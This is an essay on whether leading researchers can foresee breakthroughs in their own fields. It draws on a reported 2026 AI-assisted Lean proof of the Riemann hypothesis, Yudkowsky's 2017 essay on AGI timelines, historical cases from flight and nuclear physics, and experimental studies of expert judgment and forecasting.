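# Why researchers at the frontier may not foresee breakthroughs in their own field

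## What is being claimed, and how a missed breakthrough can count as evidence

People usually ask a field's leading scientists how soon its next great result will come, but there is an argument that these scientists are badly placed to answer. For example, according to Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao suggested in the autumn of 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, would be settled in 2050. About a month later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's users certified it as correct the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

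The argument is that scientists spend their working days on problems that current methods can't quite solve. Once they solve a problem, it becomes a routine tool or a student exercise, and they move on to a harder one. So the work feels about as hard one year before a big result as it did ten years before. A scientist who judges the remaining distance by that feeling will say "a long way off" both times, and will be wrong the second time. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2017) applied this reasoning to forecasts of human-level AI in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*.

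In this argument, frontier researchers are people who work on the hardest problems that their field's current methods can almost solve. A breakthrough is a result that most of the field had expected years later, or had thought impossible with the methods that produced it. Because this definition excludes results that most of the field saw coming, any list of breakthroughs will contain many surprised experts. We can't use such a list to estimate how often experts are surprised, because it leaves out the results that arrived on schedule.

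### Three claims

People who cite cases like the Riemann hypothesis often run together three claims:

1. Breakthroughs often surprise frontier researchers.
2. Frontier researchers' forecasts err systematically on the late side.
3. Frontier researchers judge the timing of breakthroughs worse than other people do.

Dated quotations from a researcher before and after an event are enough to show that it surprised them, and such quotations are easy to find. Häggström, a mathematician, writes that the Riemann announcement came as a huge surprise to most people, even after a year in which AI had solved several famous problems.

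It is harder to show that researchers tend to predict breakthroughs too late, because that requires counting errors in both directions, including every researcher who promised a result within five years and was still waiting after fifteen. Forecasts whose dates are still in the future also skew the count. A breakthrough before 2050 would show that a forecast of 2050 was too late, but nobody can show that the forecast was too early until 2050 has passed. Among a hundred forecasts with future dates, then, any that have already failed must have been too late, however good the forecasters were. A fair test needs forecasts whose dates have passed and that were written down before anybody knew which results would arrive.

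To show that frontier researchers judge worse than others, we need forecasts from both groups on the same question at about the same time. For the Riemann hypothesis, Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, offers a rough comparison. Häggström reports that its central estimate was 2035 only days before the proof. Taken at face value, that is nine years too late, which is better than Tao's twenty-four. But the Metaculus figure is about a month newer than Tao's, and estimates were changing fast. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the site's projection was still in the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz adds that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation in November was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

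One claim can also be true without another. A group of researchers might predict every breakthrough ten years too late and still be the best guide available, because everyone else's predictions are twenty years too late. Or their predictions might not be too late on average, but still be less accurate than those of a group of outsiders because they scatter more widely in both directions.

### Which insider?

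The type of expertise matters. A domain insider knows the task that AI is meant to master, as a number theorist knows the Riemann hypothesis or a strong Go player knows the game. A method insider knows the AI techniques that might work on it. A project insider works on the leading project and sees its unpublished results.

The number theorist and the AI researcher have different evidence. The number theorist knows which approaches have failed and why, so has a good sense of how hard the problem is for people with human tools. But that is only weak evidence of how hard it is for a machine that can try thousands of approaches and has read most of the literature. The AI researcher may know how fast models have been improving and what the next round of training will change, but can't easily tell whether the problem needs one new idea or ten. Neither knows what companies have developed but not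 yet announced.

The Riemann case shows how large that last gap can be. The timeline published with the announcement, which Mowshowitz summarises, ends on 16 November with the proof of a generalised form of the hypothesis. For the four days until the release, Alpöge and anyone he had told could have named the year of the proof without any skill at forecasting, while everyone else was still relying on forecasts of 2035 or 2050.

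So a forecast by one kind of insider is little evidence of how well other kinds forecast. Tao's reported estimate came from a domain insider. If it was wrong, it is no evidence that people who build AI systems misjudge AI. Conversely, when an employee of a leading laboratory predicts a result correctly, we should ask whether the employee understood the technology better than outsiders or had simply seen the result already. Yudkowsky relies heavily on this difference. He argues that anyone who isn't "looped in" to the leading project will think the result is about as far off as ever, right up to the announcement. Some people belong to more than one group. Alpöge, for example, is a number theorist, works at an AI company and was running the project in question.

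### Dates, medians and probabilities

A single date, such as "2050", is a point forecast, which is easy to quote but hard to interpret. The speaker may mean the most likely year, an average over all the years that seem possible, or the median, which is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. These can be far apart. A date may also leave out most of what the speaker expects. In an interview about a month before the proof, Tao said that mathematics was moving into an "industrial era" of much larger-scale work (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Someone can be right about the direction of a field, as Tao was, and still be decades off about when a particular theorem will be proved.

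Surveys of researchers usually ask for something like a median. Yudkowsky cites one by Grace and colleagues of 352 researchers who had presented work at two machine-learning conferences in 2015. Some of them were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave this a 50% chance of happening within 44 years. A median like that doesn't show the spread. One person with a median of 44 years might see a 15% chance in the next decade, and another might see almost none. If the machines arrive after eight years, the first has had a mild surprise and the second has made a serious mistake, although both gave the same date. The wording of the question also affects the answers. A randomly chosen group of the same researchers answered a similar-sounding question about when all occupations would be fully automatable, and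 their 50% date was 121 years away.

A probability forecast avoids some of this by attaching a number to an event and a deadline, such as a 10% chance that a certain theorem will have a proof by the end of 2027. But a single forecast like this can rarely be judged right or wrong. If the proof appears in time, the forecaster had still given it a 10% chance.

The remedy is to pool many forecasts and check their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which they gave a 70% chance of rain. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Someone who lives where it rains on three days in ten and announces a 30% chance every morning is also well calibrated, but their forecasts won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. To compare two forecasters,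 we also want to know which one gave higher probabilities on the days when it rained.

Some experts decline to forecast at all. Two months before the Riemann proof, the mathematician Auffinger wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that nobody in his field could predict where it would be in two years, or even in three months. Because he gave no date for a breakthrough, no later event can show that he expected one too late.

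### The twenty-sided die

The first comment under the online version of Yudkowsky's essay gives a simple model of how a good forecaster can be surprised. Someone rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, so each roll has a 1 in 20 chance of success. How many rolls should they expect to need?

If E is the expected number of rolls, then E = 1 + 0.95E, because the first roll always takes place and 95% of the time it fails, leaving E rolls still to expect. This gives E = 20. The expected number of further rolls is still 20 after three failures, or after a hundred, because earlier rolls don't affect later ones. It is also 20 just before the successful roll, when only one more is needed. As the commenter points out, the roller can know in advance that this final forecast will be far off, but can do nothing about it.

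Now suppose each roll stands for a year of research. The chance that nothing happens in the next two years is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, or about 90%. A researcher who says "I'm 90% sure we won't see this within two years" has the odds right. But about one time in ten, the result will arrive within two years anyway, and the statement will look foolish.

The die also shows how little a single-number forecast tells us about when an event will happen. The average wait is 20 rolls. The median is 14, since the chance of at least one success passes one half on the fourteenth roll. The first success is most likely to come on the next roll, because a first success on any later roll requires all the rolls before it to fail. A range that contains the answer 90% of the time could run from the second roll to the fifty-ninth. Yudkowsky suspects that the best forecasters of the past said something similar,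 "Could be tomorrow, could be decades", both when the event was a day away and when it was decades away.

Suppose next that a historian collects the last forecast that each of a thousand rollers made before succeeding. They all expected to need twenty more rolls, and they all needed one. Every forecast was nineteen rolls too late, yet nobody made a mistake. The historian produced the pattern by choosing the moment just before success. Many collections of embarrassing quotations about technology work this way. If the historian instead takes each roller's forecast from before the first roll, the errors average out to zero. Even then, about 62% of the rollers finish in fewer than twenty rolls, and a minority of very long waits brings the average up to twenty. So most experts can name a date that turns out too late, even when the dates are sound as averages.

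### What an error would look like

Researchers' forecasts can be tested by comparing the probabilities they gave with how often the events happened. Of all the events that a group gave a 5% chance of happening by some deadline, about five in a hundred should have happened by then. If thirty in a hundred did, the group badly underestimated progress, as the argument predicts. If only forty in a hundred of the results they rated at 80% arrived in time, they made the opposite error and expected progress too early.

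A small set of forecasts provides weaker evidence. If twenty events each have a 5% chance, we should expect one to happen, but three or more will happen by luck about 7.5% of the time. Four or more would be hard to attribute to luck, because the chance of that is under 2%. These figures assume that the events are independent, and in AI they often aren't. One new training method can solve a dozen problems within a few months, and the dozen missed forecasts should then count as something closer to one miss.

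A single event can still count heavily against a forecaster who gave it a tiny probability. Mowshowitz reproduces an answer from Claude, which put the chance of a Riemann proof within a 40-day window, at a given level of effort, at 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The Metaculus median of 2035 implies a little under 1% for any 40 days, if we spread the chance evenly over time, as with the die. The questions weren't identical, so the comparison is loose, but although both forecasts expected a wait, the proof favours the crowd's figure over Claude's by more than fifteen to one. According to Mowshowitz, Claude's largest mistake was to ignore a clue in the question, since people are more likely to ask about a proof in the next 40 days if somebody already has one.

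The die makes forecasting look easier than it is, because its odds never change, whereas the odds in a field rise as its tools improve. Suppose they have gone from 1 in 20 each year to 1 in 5. The chance of success within two years is now 36%, but a researcher who still assumes the old odds will put it below 10%. The argument is that people at the frontier make this mistake, giving the same answer after the odds have changed. The mistake is hard for them to notice, because a year without success feels the same at either odds. Ten failures in a row will happen 60% of the time at the old odds and 11% of the time at the new ones, so a long run of failures is some evidence that the odds were low during that run. But if the odds rose only last year, the earlier failures carry no information about the change, and a researcher who reasons from them will keep giving the old figure.

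## The argument, from Wilbur Wright in 1901 to Yudkowsky in 2017

The idea that people close to a problem misjudge when it will be solved is much older than modern AI. Yudkowsky illustrates it with powered flight and the nuclear chain reaction. Both stories have circulated for decades, but there is less evidence for what the scientists said than the retellings suggest.

### Flight and the chain reaction

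In July 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright took a new glider to the coast of North Carolina. It was larger than their last one but produced too little lift. They suspected a mistake in the formula they had used to design it, or in the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal's measurements, which they had used in the formula. Their longest glide covered 389 feet, but they went home thinking that the experiments had failed, according to *Not within a Thousand Years*, a web page on the 1901 trials. In 1908, accepting a gold medal in Paris, Wilbur confessed that he had told Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years" (quoted in the collection *Great Aviation Quotes*). The brothers made their first powered flights on 17 December 1903.

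The known versions of this forecast are later recollections, and they differ. In an account that the magazine Flying dates to about a decade later, Wilbur remembered predicting that people would fly some day, but not "within our lifetime". For a man of 34, that is nearly the same forecast as fifty years. Orville remembered the words as "Not within a thousand years would man ever fly!", which sounds more like exasperation on a long journey home. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the brothers felt almost ready to give up aeronautics at that point.

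The Wrights' outlook changed because they built a better tool. On 24 October, nine weeks after leaving camp, Wilbur wrote to their father that they had been measuring air pressure on curved surfaces in a wind tunnel (Smithsonian Education reproduces the letter). They expected to produce a table much more accurate than Lilienthal's. The fifty-year estimate had been a guess about how long flight would take people working from bad numbers, and the Wrights were already replacing those numbers that autumn.

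The second story begins on 11 September 1933, when Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, spoke at a scientific meeting in Leicester. The report in *Nature*, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), includes a warning that hopes of getting power from the transformation of atoms were "the merest moonshine". The London *Times* printed a more careful version, quoted in the physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (2011). Physicists were then splitting atoms by firing protons at them. Rutherford said that a single collision might release far more energy than the proton carried, but that on average the method would not yield energy, because most protons hit nothing useful. A contributor to *Europhysics News* (2011) points out that this is true of single reactions, and that a net energy gain requires a chain reaction.

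Other versions are much more sweeping. In New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had disproved the hope of releasing atomic energy at all. A 1939 biography has Rutherford saying that scientists were "not likely ever to be able" to control this energy for commercial use.

Historians also disagree about whether Rutherford meant it. John Jenkin, whose paper the blog post summarises, argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy but played down the prospect because he feared a terrible new weapon. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, Rutherford knew that a plentiful supply of neutrons would do it, but knew of no such supply. If Jenkin is right, the remark is not evidence of what Rutherford expected. If the *Times* quoted him accurately, he was making a correct statement about one method, and the remark is a failed forecast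 only in the sweeping versions.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled stopping for a red light on Southampton Row and having the idea while crossing the street. If a neutron could split the nucleus of some element, and each split released two neutrons, one split could cause two more, then four, then eight. A large enough lump of the element would sustain the reaction. *Moonshine*, the opening chapter of Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, dates the idea to 12 September, the day after Rutherford spoke.

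Szilard had not been working in nuclear physics in the years before he thought of the chain reaction. The established physicists who heard the idea, including G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett, were unenthusiastic. Szilard himself understood only part of the problem. He didn't know which element would work, and his first candidate, beryllium, turned out to be useless. On 21 December 1938, five years after working out the mechanism, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw a patent on the chain reaction because he had failed to make it work. That same month, two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found the evidence that uranium, the element he needed, splits when it absorbs a neutron.

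Early in 1939 Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, a leading nuclear physicist, to keep work on uranium secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked why, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and put its probability at ten per cent. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, retells the exchange. In the 2017 essay, Yudkowsky inverted the estimate, writing that Fermi "voiced 90% confidence" that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible.

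The two statements are arithmetically equivalent but differ in emphasis. The figure comes from Szilard, who was on the other side of the quarrel and was recalling it on tapes made about twenty years later. It was also an estimate about a fact of nature, whether a uranium nucleus releases spare neutrons when it splits, and Fermi gave no date. He took the possibility seriously enough to set up an experiment. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and a colleague, Walter Zinn, detected the neutrons in a single afternoon, and Fermi's own experiment soon found them too. The first self-sustaining chain reaction followed in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Herbert Anderson, a physicist on the team, credits Fermi with building it and Szilard with having invented it eight years earlier. Yudkowsky adds that Fermi said in 1940 that useful nuclear power was fifty years away, but admits to having lost the reference.

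If someone gives an event a ten per cent chance and it happens, that doesn't prove their judgment was bad. People also retell the stories of Wright, Rutherford and Fermi because they are striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often leading scientists make such mistakes.

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted these mistakes into two kinds. In a "failure of nerve", the expert has all the facts needed but won't accept where they lead. Clarke's example was the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued shortly before the Wrights flew that no combination of known materials and engines could make a practical flying machine. In a "failure of imagination", the expert reasons well from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital one that is still missing. Clarke put Rutherford in this group, because fission wasn't discovered until after Rutherford's death in 1937.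 He concluded from Rutherford's case that the acknowledged master of a field is not the most reliable guide to its future, because too much knowledge can clog the imagination. One example is a weak basis for such a rule, and a weaker one if Rutherford was hiding what he thought. But the distinction is useful because the two mistakes call for different precautions. An expert can guard against a failure of nerve by doing the calculation and believing the answer, but can only prepare for a missing fact by leaving room for it in the forecast.

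### Can anyone predict a discovery?

If the missing fact is all that makes a discovery hard to predict, perhaps nobody can predict one. The philosopher Karl Popper argued something close to this in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its future. The growth of knowledge strongly affects history, he argued, and no scientific method can predict the content of knowledge we don't yet have. If knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", because anyone who anticipated it would already know it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history where it depends on new knowledge.

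Alasdair MacIntyre turned this into a story in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Stone Age, one person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and another asks what a wheel is. The first describes a hub, spokes and a rim, then stops, aghast, because nobody is going to invent the wheel now that the speaker has just done it. To predict an invention we must say what it is, which for a truly new idea amounts to inventing it.

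But suppose the prediction had been that within ten years somebody would find a much easier way to move heavy loads. That prediction has a deadline and a test for success, but leaves the design to the inventor. Most of the breakthroughs that people try to forecast in AI and mathematics are of this kind. A forecaster could say exactly what would count as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without knowing how the proof would go. Popper's argument rules out predicting the steps of the proof, but not the year it is found. Popper himself allowed that his argument leaves many kinds of social prediction possible.

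Szilard recalled that in 1932 he read *The World Set Free*, a novel H. G. Wells wrote in 1913. Wells placed the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933, and two French physicists announced it within months of Szilard's walk through London. Wells also set a world war with atomic bombs in 1956, eleven years after the real bombs fell. A novelist who names several dates will sometimes get one right, so this is poor evidence of skill. But it does show that someone can predict a date correctly without knowing anything about how the discovery will come about.

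Somebody who forecasts the date of a breakthrough without knowing what it will consist of has to rely on evidence such as how often similar problems have been solved, how quickly a measured ability is improving, or how many people are working on the problem. These are unlikely to pinpoint a single year, because the forecaster can't count the missing pieces. Yudkowsky makes this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. He argues that to know AGI is decades away, we would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each is to find, and we're unlikely to know that until the puzzle is complete.

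### Yudkowsky's five steps

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 against people who wanted to put off AGI safety work until AGI was clearly near. He said this would never be clear, because expert opinion would look much the same until almost the end. His argument has five steps, some stronger than others.

Yudkowsky's argument begins with a state of mind, which he describes as "I don't see how to do the thing". Researchers can be in that state fifty years before a result, two years before it, or even after it if they haven't heard the news. If they are equally likely to be in it at all of these times, we can't use it to estimate how far away the result is. That condition holds for the twenty-sided die, but in research the outlook can change. Hahn and Strassmann's discovery transformed Szilard's within days. How often the outlook stays the same is therefore a question of fact, and a few remembered remarks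 are only weak evidence about it.

Yudkowsky then argues that timing depends on peak knowledge, meaning what the best-informed people in a field know. An invention arrives when one group has all the pieces, even if everyone else has only a few. The average researcher therefore needs to allow for other people's ideas that he or she has never heard of, and Yudkowsky thinks that people rarely do. The early history of flight shows how wide this gap in knowledge can become. By the end of 1905 the Wrights had flown for 38 minutes and more than 24 miles, according to *The Beginning of Human Flight*. Yudkowsky notes that four years after the first flight, some respected intellectuals still said that flying machines were impossible.

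The gap between what the leaders know and what other researchers know depends on what the leaders publish. In the spring of 1939 the French physicist Frédéric Joliot and his co-workers reported in *Nature* that uranium releases neutrons when it splits, so any physicist could read the most important fact in the field. By the end of 1942 the leading work was secret. The point about peak knowledge is therefore much stronger for a closed project than for an open one.

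The third step concerns tools. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how far back one would have to go before a single computer-science graduate in 2017 could do in a week whatever the whole research community could do with neural networks at that earlier date. The most common answer was five years. Better chips, software and training methods had made the hardest work of 2012 routine. The Wrights' wind tunnel fits this pattern well. But this evidence is about work that was already possible and became easy, so it doesn't show when something that nobody can do will become possible. That may need the same steady improvement in tools, or it may need a discovery like fission, which Szilard couldn't have hurried by building better apparatus for beryllium.

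Yudkowsky found that the heads of AI laboratories gave the same three reasons for thinking AGI was far off: they didn't know how to build it, their present work was very hard, and the systems they dealt with every day were still stupid. He objects most to the second reason. Frontier researchers find their work hard however fast the field advances, he argues, because they are paid well to do what a graduate student couldn't do in a week.

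This is a good reason not to judge how far off a breakthrough is by how hard the work feels, but it doesn't show that researchers do so. Yudkowsky infers that they do from what they emphasise in popular articles, and from never having found one who had written down an attempt to correct for that feeling. However, people who write for the public often leave out their best reasons, and a researcher can complain that the work is hard while basing a forecast on something else.

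Yudkowsky's last step is to argue that most confident claims that AGI is distant rest on no model of progress. He says that anyone who knows what will still be impossible in ten years should be able to say what will be impossible in two, yet a panel of well-known researchers hesitated when he asked for the least impressive feat they were confident would still be impossible in two years. This argument is weaker than it looks. I can be sure that nobody will run a mile in two minutes in the next ten years and still hesitate if you ask for the slowest time that nobody will beat in the next two. Finding the exact edge of the possible is harder than naming something far beyond it. But the hesitation does show that the panel couldn't say where the edge was. That should have worried any of them who was sure that AGI lay far beyond it, because judging that distance depends partly on knowing where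 the edge is.

Some people did have models of how AI would progress. A machine-learning practitioner who replied under the essay expected a long wait for several reasons. On many tests, scores were rising only in proportion to the computing power researchers used. Systems were very weak at applying what they had learned from one problem to another, and human-like intelligence probably needed new theoretical ideas. The practitioner was therefore confident that nobody would build AGI in five to ten years using only concepts already published by 2017. Later evidence can count for or against each of these claims about how AI works. But the practitioner also admitted to giving inconsistent answers when pressed for dates, which is roughly what Yudkowsky would have predicted.

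### What the leaders could see

Yudkowsky moves between a strong claim and a weak one in his essay. The strong claim is that even the people at the front of a field can't see a breakthrough coming years ahead. He writes that major developments "very often" still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to scientists in the inner circle. The weak claim is that people outside the leading project can't see a breakthrough coming from what they know themselves.

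Yudkowsky's examples for the strong version are Wilbur Wright, a little over two years before the first flight, and Fermi, nearly four years before the first chain reaction. Wright is the better example, since he was then about as close to the solution as anyone. Fermi's case is less clear, because there was no leading project in January 1939. Fission had been discovered only weeks earlier, nobody had measured the neutrons, and Fermi was giving odds on how that measurement would turn out. Szilard fits the strong version only in part, because he had described the chain reaction in a 1934 patent application but gave up on it four years before it worked.

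All three changed their minds well before their breakthroughs. The Wrights applied for patents nine months before they flew, according to *They Wouldn't Believe* (Harper's Magazine, 1955). By July 1939, Szilard's calculations for a reactor of uranium and graphite looked promising enough for him to ask the US Navy for money. Yudkowsky says that three months before the pile worked, Fermi no longer thought it impossible or decades away, because by then he "saw how to do it". The argument therefore supports the claim that insiders fail to foresee a breakthrough when it is several years away, but see it coming quite well after that. Yudkowsky likewise limits confident predictions to one or two years ahead.

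The weak version is much better supported and less surprising. When the first nuclear reactor started up in a squash court at the University of Chicago, a physicist elsewhere with no connection to the project had no direct way of knowing. Outsiders can't get the date of a breakthrough by consulting their own sense of how to solve the problem. Their forecasts aren't necessarily worthless, though, because they can still use trends, the record of similar problems, or the behaviour of people who know more than they do.

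If the strong version were true right up to the breakthrough, there would be nobody worth asking for advice. If only the weak version is true, the people inside the leading project are worth asking, at least about the next year or two. But they may have reasons to keep quiet, as Szilard did in 1939, or to exaggerate.

### What follows about dates

Yudkowsky's argument removes a reason for confidence that AGI is far off. It doesn't give a reason to expect AGI soon, though readers sometimes take it that way. Yudkowsky himself acknowledges that people were also saying "fifty years" sixty years ago, and he doesn't claim that a technology always arrives two years after somebody says it is fifty years away.

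Before some recent evidence, one commenter on the essay had spread the chance of AGI almost evenly over the next hundred years, with 5% left for any later time. That comes to 0.95% a year, which gives a 9.5% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within about 53. Someone could accept all five of Yudkowsky's steps and keep this forecast. They couldn't justify a ten-year forecast of 0.1% on the grounds that the work still feels very hard. They also couldn't justify 90%, because a person who can't count the missing pieces can't know that there are few of them. Predicting a near date requires separate evidence, such as a measured trend or news from inside a project.

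The practitioner who defended long forecasts also objected to how Yudkowsky uses peak knowledge. A secret laboratory could always be far ahead of everything in print, but seeing no sign of one is still weak evidence that it doesn't exist. The practitioner added that about half the time, new papers from the top conferences prompted the reaction "we can do that now?!", and the other half, disappointed surprise that nobody could do it already. If secret research were far ahead of public research, the two reactions shouldn't be so evenly balanced, unless the people keeping the secrets were unusually careful about what they let out.

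A hypothetical example shows how weak such evidence can be. Suppose we start with a 10% chance that a breakthrough will come within two years. Suppose also that 95% of researchers outside the leading project will say they see no way to do it if it is further off than that, and 80% will still say so if it is within two years. If we ask one of them and get that answer, the chance that the breakthrough is near falls only from 10% to about 8.6%.

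The head of the leading project could be asked the same question. If the result is more than two years away, assume a 95% chance that the leader, too, sees no way to get there. If it is within two years, the leader will probably have some idea how to get there, so assume only a 5% chance of seeing no way. An honest "no way in sight" then lowers the probability of a result within two years from 10% to about 0.6%, which makes it far more informative than the same answer from an outsider. These percentages are invented, but the comparison depends only on whether insiders begin to see the way before the end, as Fermi and the Wrights did. If the strong version held all the way to the end, the leader's answer would be as uninformative as anyone else's.

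A year with no visible progress is fairly good evidence that there has been none if a field's leaders publish within weeks, but much weaker evidence if they keep their results to themselves. Outsiders may not know which situation they are in.

Yudkowsky also concluded that no event will ever make it generally acceptable to say that AGI is near, because every sign short of AGI itself will be open to dispute. Katja Grace (2021), who led the survey of 352 researchers, replied that a group's opinion can become much more correct without such an event, for example because a few people risk embarrassment first and make it easier for others to follow. If she is right, experts' forecasts could improve gradually while the work itself feels as hard as ever.

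## Experiments on whether closeness to a problem distorts judgment

Yudkowsky used what frontier researchers emphasise in popular articles to infer how they judge the distance to a breakthrough. Experiments offer a better test. Psychologists and economists have watched experts solve problems, randomly assigned experts to judge proposals, and compared experts' forecasts with what happened. Knowing a problem well makes some things harder to see and others easier, and the balance varies by task.

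### A familiar solution can hide a better one

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, gave strong chess players a position they could win in two ways: by the smothered mate, a well-known sequence in which a knight checkmates a king boxed in by its own pieces, or by a quicker but less familiar sequence. According to Scientific American's *How Psychologists Study the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, the players had to find the fastest win, but once they had noticed the smothered mate they seemed unable to see the better solution. When the experimenters moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, the players found the quicker win, which shows that the familiar idea had blocked a solution they had the skill to find.

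The experimenters also tracked the players' eyes. The players said they were looking for a better solution, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the one they already had. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. If the same thing happens in research, scientists can honestly report that they searched for another approach when they never got far from the usual one.

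*Inflexibility of Experts*, a companion study by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, found that a familiar solution could reduce experts' performance to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker. But the effect was smaller in stronger players, so the greatest experts aren't necessarily the most blinkered.

In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tested novices as well as experts and varied how good the familiar move was. When it was good but not the best, the experts and novices who chose it kept looking at it throughout. Some experts gradually looked away and found the best move. When the familiar move was a blunder, every expert and most novices avoided it.

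Fixation therefore seems to be strongest when the usual method works fairly well. Frontier researchers are in this situation, since a productive method gives them little reason to look elsewhere. But a chess player works alone on a problem for minutes, while a research field has years and thousands of people with different habits, so they needn't all share one person's blind spot. The experimenters also measured only whether players found a solution, and didn't ask them to predict how long someone else would take to find one.

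### Harsher judges and kinder ones

Grant reviewing is closer to forecasting, because reviewers must judge research that hasn't been finished. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition attracted 150 short proposals for research on diseases of the hormone system. The experimenters recruited 142 accomplished medical researchers, only some of whom had published on these diseases, and gave each of them 15 randomly chosen proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which produced 2,130 scores. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

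The experimenters measured how close a reviewer was to a proposal by comparing the standard medical keywords for the proposal with those for the reviewer's own publications. The closest reviewers gave scores 1.1 points lower than the most distant reviewers did in one analysis, and 0.86 points lower in a stricter analysis that allowed for some reviewers being more generous in general. Because proposals were assigned to reviewers at random, the closeness itself must have caused the difference.

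Boudreau and colleagues favour the explanation that specialists notice more. Any good scientist can usually see a proposal's promise, but its technical problems are visible mainly to people who have encountered them before, so extra knowledge reveals more faults than merits. This is the nearest thing to experimental support for the idea that working on a problem makes progress look less likely. But nobody observed how good the proposals really were, so the specialists may have been too harsh, or the outsiders may have been too generous because they missed real flaws.

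Novel proposals also scored lower. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth, and among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. This evidence is weaker because the experimenters couldn't assign novelty at random. They controlled for the applicants' publication records and other features of the proposals, but they accept that very novel work may succeed less often.

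Harsh judgments can also spread from one evaluator to another. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators saw other people's scores before finalizing their own. They were more likely to lower their score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones. A group that discusses a bold idea may therefore end up more pessimistic about it than its members were at the start.

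The economist Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that closeness worked in the opposite direction. Li studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists score grant applications. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), describes data on almost 100,000 applications. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

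Scientists whom many reviewers cite are probably better scientists, so a simple comparison would have confused favouritism with merit. Committees have both permanent and temporary members, and the permanent ones carry more weight. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. In the draft, each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as if the application's quality had improved by a quarter of a standard deviation.

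The reviewers favoured their own areas, but they were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones there. Li measured quality by later citations. For rejected applications, Li found these by matching the applications' titles with papers the applicants went on to publish. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimated that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%, so the gain from expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias.

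The study is limited as evidence about breakthroughs for two reasons. Researchers tend to cite work that their field already values, so citation counts may understate the value of ideas that the field was slow to accept. Also, Li could trace rejected applications only because many applicants had nearly finished the research before applying. The reviewers were therefore judging work with solid preliminary results, where detailed knowledge should help most.

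Differences in method may explain why close reviewers were harsher in one study and kinder in the other. Boudreau and colleagues point out that their reviewers worked alone and didn't know the applicants' names, while NIH reviewers knew the names and discussed the applications together. The studies also measured closeness differently. A specialist who works on the same disease as an applicant but has never cited them counts as close in Boudreau's study but not in the NIH study, and people probably think well of work they have chosen to cite.

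If closeness to a problem can distort judgment in either direction, it can't by itself explain forecasts that are consistently too late. An AI researcher might be too hopeful about the approach they have spent ten years on and too dismissive of a rival one. Their forecast of a breakthrough could then be too early or too late, depending on which approach they think it needs.

### Experts against simple rules

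For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected probability forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts over about two decades. On their own subjects, specialists did little better than well-read experts from other fields, and neither group could reliably beat simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Students who had read only a short briefing did worse than both groups, so knowledge helped at first, but the benefit soon levelled off.

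How the experts thought mattered more to their accuracy than what they specialised in. Those who explained everything with one big theory forecast worse than those who drew on several. They did especially badly on long-range questions in their own specialism, where they knew the most facts that they could make fit the theory. Their attachment to a theory resembles the chess players' fixation on the smothered mate. But political experts seldom get the quick, clear evidence of their mistakes that an engineer gets when a machine fails.

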